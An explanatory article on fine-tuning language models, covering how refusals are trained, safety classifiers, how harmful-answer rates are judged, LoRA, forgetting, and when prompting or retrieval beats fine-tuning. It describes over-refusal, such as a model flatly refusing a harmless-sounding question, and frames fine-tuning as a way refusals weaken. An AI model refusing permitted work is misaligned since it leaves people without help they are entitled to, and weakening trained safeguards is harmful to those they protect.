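# Fine-tuning language models: when it is needed and how it can weaken refusals

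## What is fine-tuning, and how does a model learn to refuse?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Other people can then fine-tune the assistant again, for example to write in a house style or sort legal documents. That later training can weaken the assistant's refusals, sometimes without anyone intending it.

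### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a list of probabilities for what comes next. The text goes in as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a non-technical guide for researchers. The model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine how it turns tokens into probabilities. To produce an answer, software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

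Pretraining sets the values of the model's weights. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it only continues text. If given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain quizzes as well as replies.

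Developers usually apply three kinds of fine-tuning to make an aligned model, one that follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers that are paired with prompts.

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this method does not need a separate model to score answers.

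In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a simple rule that checks whether the result is right.

Most companies don't publish how much of a model's training goes to each stage or to safety, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the larger base model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days, including initial pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The three later stages took about 9 days, including repeat runs, and only a small share of their data directly taught this model to refuse. Safety prompts made up roughly 86,000 of the 2.25 million supervised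 examples, or 3.8%, and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs. The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category.

### What one training pair does

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of supervised fine-tuning as follows:

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),  for i = 1 to m

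Here m is the number of training examples, and i labels each one. The system prompt sᵢ is the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, uᵢ is the user's message, and aᵢ is the target answer. θ is the starting weights, and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. p(…) is the probability that the changed model assigns to the target answer, given that system prompt and message. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Σ adds up the penalties. The goal is to find the change in the weights that makes the target answers, taken together, as probable as possible.

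The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, scored only on the answers somebody chose. Training builds up Δθ in small steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

Suppose a base model has only three possible continuations of "What is the capital of Norway?", and the only fine-tuning example pairs that question with the answer "Oslo".

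| Continuation | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 20% | 46% |
| Another quiz question | 50% | 31% |
| A forum signature | 30% | 23% |

The penalty at the start is −log 0.20, or 1.61 with natural logarithms. The model gives each continuation a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The quickest way to lower the penalty is to raise the target's score in proportion to its shortfall (1 − 0.20 = 0.80) and lower each other score in proportion to its own probability (0.50 and 0.30). Changing the scores by exactly these amounts and converting them back gives the probabilities in the right-hand column and reduces the penalty to 0.78. The continuations about quizzes and forums became less likely because "Oslo" became more likely, although the training pair contained nothing about either.

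Real training cannot move the scores for one prompt alone. It moves weights, and every prompt runs through the same weights, so a pair about Norway also makes a short, direct answer a little likelier for a question about Peru. This spillover is what makes fine-tuning useful, since a modest number of examples can teach a general habit. It also means that training on one subject can disturb behaviour on another. (Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction.)

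### Teaching refusals

A model learns to refuse in the same way it learns to answer the Norway question with "Oslo", but from safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. A model trained only on these would soon refuse everything, so developers mix them with ordinary requests and answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the mixture as a weighted sum: α times the penalty computed on refusals of harmful requests, plus (1 − α) times the penalty computed on normal answers to harmless ones, with α between 0 and 1. Raising α emphasizes safety but may make the model less useful. Preference training can also teach refusal, by treating it as the better answer of a pair, and so can reinforcement learning, by rewarding it.

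The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Barolo warns researchers to expect it with legitimate questions about sensitive topics, historical events or controversial policies. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, an earlier project that *RISA* (2026) summarises, found that a small number of safety examples improved safety, while too many made models refuse safe prompts.

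Until August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its models to judge a request and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this approach could fail, using two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. Both asked for the same technical details, but OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

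The replacement, safe-completion training, limits what the answer may contain. In the supervised stage, the model learns to consult a written safety policy and choose one of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As an illustration, a detailed but dangerous answer would score 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is completely safe but hardly helpful, so it might score 0.1, while a refusal that suggests a lawful way of doing the job might score 0.5. On the fireworks question, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows the newer GPT-5 withholding the specifications and directing the user to published standards and licensed professionals.

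OpenAI ran its own tests of the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The cleanest comparison is between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to ambiguous requests and did about as well on openly malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on illicit behaviour. Outside reviewers looked at a separate sample on illicit behaviour and rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. The gap was wider between the commercial models. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on malicious ones, but Yuan and colleagues point out that those two models differ in many other ways. The automatic helpfulness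 scores also need careful interpretation, because a bare refusal gets the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, under their rubric, so a refusal with any useful advice was bound to score higher.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on refusals that include an explanation and offer safer alternatives. A refusal today may run to several paragraphs and contain real help, which makes it harder to recognise than "I can't help with that".

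### Filters, open weights and fine-tuning services

A request may fail for reasons other than the model's training. Providers also run safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect restricted requests and harmful outputs. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its Fable models are among the most capable sold to the public. When a classifier flags something in a Fable conversation, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The company's guide for programmers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), distinguishes these blocks from cases in which the model itself declines.

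Like trained refusals, filters stop some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Filters are easier to adjust, because the provider can retrain the small classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic did so for biology in August 2026 and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model in its own tests. Fine-tuning a model changes its weights but leaves a separate filter unchanged, though the filter only works where somebody runs it.

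Whether anyone filters a model's requests and answers depends on how the model reaches its users. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 3, anyone can download the weights, run them and train them further. The download includes the refusals trained into the weights but not a filter, which the person running the copy can choose to add. Other companies keep their weights private, and some of them sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never receives the weights. The provider can inspect the examples before training and screen requests and answers afterwards.

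OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, one of the best-known. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page states that the service has not accepted new customers since 7 May 2026, and that remaining customers will be unable to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

### Measuring refusal

To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests and calculate the share it answers. This share is the harmful-answer rate, which papers call the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, 330 in all. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, giving it each request and answer along with the usage policy and a marking guide. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm,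 and only answers that scored 5 counted towards the rate.

Each of those choices affects the number. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic judges on 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the same attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the same answers by hand and got 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Some judges counted every answer that was not a refusal, so an obviously absurd joke in reply to a request for fake news counted as a successful attack. Others counted only text that could plausibly do harm. One judge scored answers on a five-point scale. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score, as Qi and colleagues had, gave 1.3%. Two of the judges even ranked the two models in opposite order. One had missed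 many answers containing misinformation, and the other had flagged refusals because they mentioned weapons.

Newer judges still disagree. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of AI agents that work across several online services, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 46.0% of scenarios according to one current model and 23.6% according to another. For Claude Opus 4.8, the first judge gave the lower figure, 16.4% against 19.6%, so a fixed conversion between the judges would fail. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) also found that the gap between two widely used judges changed with the model and the attack, although one judge consistently reported lower rates.

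Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow per request. Some allow one, while others allow several and count the best. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens such mismatches to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show which treatment works better.

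Large differences measured with a single judge are more reliable. Wan and colleagues tested eight judges, and under all of them one method of defeating refusals scored far above another, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. So if a team uses the same judge before and after fine-tuning and the rate rises from almost nothing to most of the requests, the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the increase. A difference of a few points between two papers could come from the judge alone.

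## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

Full fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights without adding new parts. The shift, Δθ, holds one adjustment for every weight. Each adjustment is usually tiny compared with the weight it alters, but there are billions of them, so the fine-tuned model takes up as much storage as the original. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), one customised copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred would have needed 35 terabytes.

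### How LoRA works

Their method, LoRA, makes the stored change far smaller. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix, W, to get the list it passes on. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA goes like this:

1. Freeze W, so that training cannot alter it.
2. Create two thin matrices: A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product, BA, has the same shape as W. The number 16 is the rank, which the person training the model chooses.
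3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Train only A and B. The layer now computes Wx + BAx, usually with a fixed multiplier on the second term.
5. Afterwards, either add BA to W for good, which gives a model of the original size and speed, or store it separately and swap in another correction when the job changes.

W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, about 0.8% as many. But the correction can depend on only 16 features of its input, because A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16 and B turns those 16 into 4,096 outputs. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs few such features. In their tests, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, and for GPT-3 the correction could be as small as 35 megabytes.

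Later researchers doubted that this held generally. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned just as well from small and medium-sized datasets if it was applied to all the layers and its learning rate (the size of each training step) was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than A and B could store.

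Even rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning, because the training supplies less information than a rank-1 correction can hold. Each attempt at a maths problem is marked only right or wrong, which gives about one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers. LoRA also needs only about two thirds as much computation per training pass as full fine-tuning, because it doesn't compute changes to W.

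### New abilities or old ones?

Such a small correction may be enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant because the predictor already has most of the assistant's abilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of leading chatbots. The workers rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the training examples showed a full or partial refusal, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

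However, those comparisons rewarded style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3 model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. GPT-4o, as judge, still preferred the LIMA model's answers 84% of the time. They also found that about 100 examples were enough to get the format of a model's answers right, while its reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. This badly weakens LIMA's main evidence, because a judge can prefer the answers of the less capable model.

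Steady improvement doesn't prove that training created the ability, though. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, recast the question as one about information. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T at score δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

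The program can contain a prompt, training data or a LoRA correction. If a short program is enough, the model must already have held most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, so the team searched for the shortest programs they could find. Without a program, none of their base models scored above 29.6% on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%, and one of up to 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. When the team replaced the smaller Olmo 3's pretrained weights with random ones, no program they found raised its score above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

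That last comparison is hard to explain unless pretraining supplies most of the ability. But the final few points can require a large program. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion weights, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. So Raghavendra and colleagues can be right that training on more than a few examples can improve a model further, even though most of the early gain comes from what the model already had.

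Refusals look like one of the shallower changes. *LIMA* needed few examples of them, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that adjusting only the model's final output step was enough for safety but left a gap in maths performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to using that as a general test of shallowness, because retraining the output step is an inefficient way to adapt a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the hypothesis held for the models' internal representation of a text, but that in some fine-tuned models, including Gemma 3, less of that information was available at the point where the model gives its answer.

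Ordinary test scores can't show whether fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, scores can start at zero and improve with training in both cases. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability.

The training method also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Experiments on reinforcement learning conflict. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined six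 common algorithms and found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions the trained models gave. It also found that training on a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could produce, using artificial programming problems designed to require procedures the base model lacked.

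The second study's reward scheme may explain much of the disagreement. A model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* avoided this by giving intermediate rewards first and requiring fully correct programs later. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something new, but a small dataset mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

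### Adding facts

Facts are a harder test, because a company's product manual may contain some that no prompt could draw out of the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 thousands of factual questions. They asked each question repeatedly, with varied examples in the prompt, and classed it as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown questions.

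The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the team stopped training early, when a copy had learned few of these facts, they did almost no harm. If training continued until the copy had memorised everything, it gave more wrong answers to questions outside the training set, and the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, a copy trained only on unknown facts scored 96% at the early stopping point and 56% at the end of training.

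*Stick to What You Know* (2026) and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) have since reproduced the effect. Kaplan et al. also looked for the cause. In their main experiment, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. Accuracy held steady when they left the new facts out of the training data, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

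Their explanation is interference between similar names. They taught models invented places with names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and compared the result with teaching places named by random codes. After a million city-like names, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. After a million codes, it had dropped by at most 4. A model that learned that Bergadena is in Greece might then place Milan there too. In simplified form, they write the side effect of one training step as

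change in Milan's score for "Greece" = η × (push towards "Greece") × ρ

where η is the learning rate and ρ measures how much the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap. A random code overlaps very little with Milan, so ρ is close to zero and Milan's score barely moves.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit this forgetting. The first is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The model learned the question-and-answer format and kept its old facts but picked up only 1% of the new ones, so this method suits someone who wants to teach a new format and no new knowledge. The second, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. The tests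 used models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so the size of the benefit for much larger models is uncertain.

Fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model, but a few hundred question-and-answer pairs are a poor way to do it, and retrieval avoids the training altogether. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, note that specialist documents seldom repeat a fact, which gives training little to work with. The usual remedy is to have a powerful model paraphrase the documents many times, which is expensive. Their cheaper method replaces random tokens in the input and leaves the target text unchanged, so each document yields many different training examples. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, got strong results by using a small set of careful prompts to generate large amounts of synthetic text from the source.

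### Catastrophic forgetting

Losing old facts is one form of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages abilities the model already had. The training penalty measures only mistakes on the new examples, so a change to the weights that improves those answers lowers the penalty even if it ruins the model's French.

The training method strongly affects how much fine-tuning harms a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on each of three tasks (maths, science questions and tool use). They used supervised fine-tuning for some versions and reinforcement learning for others, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on those benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only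 when the benchmark scores fell substantially, and the drop was sharpest when the new task was maths.

What predicted forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to an answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and Σ sums the terms over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if training has not changed any of these probabilities.

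One of their experiments used pictures of handwritten digits. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so a model could be right in many ways. The invented figures below show two ways of being right 98% of the time on a picture of a 4.

| Answer | Before training | After rewarding any even answer | After training on a fixed label, "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 40% | 78% | 1% |
| "8" | 10% | 20% | 97% |
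| An odd digit | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.27 | 2.86 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces, so it tends to strengthen correct answers that were already likely. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the dataset contains, even answers it was very unlikely to give. In the digit experiment, KL divergence (how far the model's output probabilities had shifted) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

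To test this explanation, the team built a supervised dataset for the digits with the smallest possible divergence. Training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers also preserved old skills well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to its use of the model's own outputs, across several tasks and model families. We can't tell from either result how strong the effect is in the largest commercial models.

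Supervised fine-tuning can gain the same advantage. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some of the model's own earlier outputs into the training data while teaching it a series of tasks. In the hardest test, ordinary training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying 10% reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and replaying 1% reduced it to 2.3.

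LoRA is often recommended as another protection, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned model ended with higher accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train only a small number of weights, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

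Much of LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning may be due to the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the familiar finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less only when it judged each method at the rate that was best for learning. Across a range of rates, and with the same optimizer (the rule for updating weights) as in pretraining, some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Kaplan and colleagues also found that LoRA did little to protect existing facts. Limiting the number of trainable weights evidently doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will stay close to the original's.

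### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning reliably changes:

- format, such as always replying in a fixed template
- tone, such as a company's house style
- habits, including how readily a model refuses
- narrow skills, given enough good examples or an automatic way to check answers

It changes these less reliably:

- knowledge, which takes many rewordings to add and can disturb related facts
- general reasoning, where better scores on one kind of problem may not carry over to others

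## Why do most people not need to fine-tune a model?

Most people who consider fine-tuning can fix their problem without it. A few sentences of instruction can usually change a model's format, tone or habits, and users can put missing facts in the prompt.

| Complaint | What to try first |
|---|---|
| "The tone is wrong" or "it ignores my template" | Clearer instructions |
| "It doesn't understand what I count as a good answer" | Examples in the prompt |
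| "I have to repeat myself in every conversation" | Saved preferences |
| "It does not know my files" | Supplied documents or retrieval |
| "It gets sums wrong" or "it doesn't know today's prices" | Tools |
| "It isn't good enough at this subject" | A different model |

Instructions can change more of a model's behavior than they used to. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as concise and direct by default, and advises developers to specify the personality, warmth and formatting they want if the model will talk to customers. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplies a prompt of a few sentences that encourages the model to finish a task without stopping to ask questions. Revising an instruction takes minutes, while changing a trained-in tone requires another round of training. Saved preferences can adjust the same behavior, because they are instructions that a chatbot stores and adds to each new conversation.

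A tool is a program the model can call, such as a calculator or a web search, and it can make fine-tuning unnecessary. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a large set of medical benchmarks. Without a calculator, the models' average score on medical calculations was only 44%. More training might improve a model's arithmetic, but a calculator already gets it right. Training also can't give a model current information, such as this afternoon's flight prices, but a web search can.

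### Examples in the prompt or in the training data?

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. A lawyer who can't define a good case summary can paste three good examples into the prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. One might therefore expect a model to learn more by training on them.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared putting a set of documents in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with fine-tuning the model on the same set. The documents described invented people or used nonsense words, so the model could not already know the answers.

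In one test, the documents gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The questions gave the description and asked which of four names matched it. The model was nearly always right when the documents were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was nearly always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing. It tended to choose other names that had appeared as answers during training.

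The advantage of prompting was smaller in other tests, including one that used nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a larger set of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some relations, perhaps because it could work out the answer from related facts. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped when they contained only one fact about a category.

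Fine-tuning often matched or beat prompting once Lampinen and colleagues showed the model the documents, asked it to write out what followed from them, and added those conclusions to the training set. This helps people who have to fine-tune, but it requires a model that can already work out the answers from a prompt. The team tested only one model, and much of the material was nonsense, so the gap between fine-tuning and prompting could be larger or smaller for current models on ordinary documents.

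### Supplying facts

Putting everything in the prompt has limits. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only about one document in eight, partly because the model got worse at using the documents as the prompt grew. Retrieval avoids this by choosing a few relevant passages for each question. The system that Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built for *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* is typical:

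1. Software cuts the documents into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens.
2. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the 20 passages with the most similar numbers.
4. Another model ranks those 20 against the question, and the best four go into the prompt.

Yang and colleagues compared retrieval with further training as ways to give models facts they could not have seen. They wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, each of which required combining several facts, and tested three older models with about 7 billion weights. Without either method, the models scored 28% to 33%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on the raw articles raised scores to only 32% to 39%, while retrieval raised them to 65% to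 75%.

Training on question-and-answer pairs scored highest, at 81% to 88%. This is evidence for fine-tuning, but the test favoured it. The training and test questions came from the same passages, though a different AI model wrote each set. The team also gave the fine-tuned models an output layer that could only choose between the listed options. Some of the gain may therefore have come from practice at this kind of question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with supervised fine-tuning in general. A company would also need to write thousands of questions about its own documents, and more whenever the documents changed, whereas with retrieval it only has to replace the old file.

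Commercial fine-tuning services did much worse at teaching facts in *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which tested five OpenAI and Google models. The OpenAI models could repeat the answers from their training data almost perfectly but often couldn't use them. For example, after learning how much invented people weighed, the most improved model went from 38% to 45% accuracy at saying whether a person weighed more than 150 pounds, and no model got better at saying which of two people was heavier. Across all five models, accuracy on reworded or related questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for changes to things the models already knew, such as medical guidelines. These results are for 2024 models at the services' default settings, and the two Google models, which struggled even to memorise the answers, lowered the averages.

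Fine-tuning sometimes works better than retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared a general model of 4 billion weights with MedGemma, a medical model of the same size, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model got 46.4% right and MedGemma got 53.3%. Adding retrieved passages did not improve either model's score by a statistically significant amount. But the passages were explanations of questions from a different medical exam, so they may often have lacked the information the models needed. Retrieval is easier when a document, such as a staff handbook, states the answer outright.

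On balance, the evidence still favours trying retrieval first when a model lacks facts. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evaluations in which retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning, both on facts the model had already seen and on new ones. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default way for companies to answer questions about their own documents. The paper identifies its main weakness as search errors, because the model will repeat what a passage says even if it is the wrong passage. Users should therefore check which passages the search found before blaming the model for a wrong answer.

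### Specialist and general models in medicine

Medicine is the best-documented test of whether a specialist subject needs a specially trained model, and in early 2023 it seemed to need one. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million weights, trained on hospital notes, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were only given examples in their prompts.

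By November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had reported the opposite result on medical exams. Its method, Medprompt, does not change GPT-4's weights. For each exam question, software finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers and step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer.

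With the Medprompt prompting method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, the same 1,273 licensing-exam questions that Buskila later used. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. With five ordinary examples in place of Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, below Med-PaLM 2. To check that they hadn't tailored the method to the test, the team set aside a fifth of the questions in each of nine datasets until the end. Average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

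Medprompt used a large set of exam questions with known answers, the same material someone would need for fine-tuning. Its results show that a team with such data can get a great deal from it without training. However, the comparison was not a controlled test of prompting against training, because Med-PaLM 2 was built on a different model from GPT-4.

The elaborate prompt was soon outdated too. In *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score, so examples are worth testing before relying on them. On 275 questions from a Japanese medical licensing exam held after its training cutoff, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. o1-preview cost more to run, but users only had to switch models.

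More recently, Warner and colleagues separated the effect of medical training from the quality of the underlying model by comparing medical models with the general ones they were built on. They gave each model a win rate that reflects how it did against the others. On tasks with checkable answers, medical training raised the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 from 46.1% to 50.2% and the 4-billion-weight version from 32.1% to 37.8%, but general commercial models took the top five places. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth with 59.8%, just behind the general Qwen3 model it was built on. On open-ended questions, Baichuan-M3 scored 56.8% to that Qwen3 model's 51.6% and finished third, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1.

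*Tug of Watts* (2026) provides similar evidence. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model raised its average across several medical exams from 74.7% to 81.0%. On MedQA, however, the fine-tuned model scored 72.3%, below the 78.9% that GPT-4 scored with a plain prompt in 2023. Medical training doesn't always improve on the general model, either. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared specialist models with their general counterparts on questions that required a critical reading of research articles, and found a significant difference in only one pair.

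Fine-tuning often improves a model, but switching to a stronger general model usually improves the answers more. People who can choose any model should try a stronger one first. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers has a better reason to fine-tune it.

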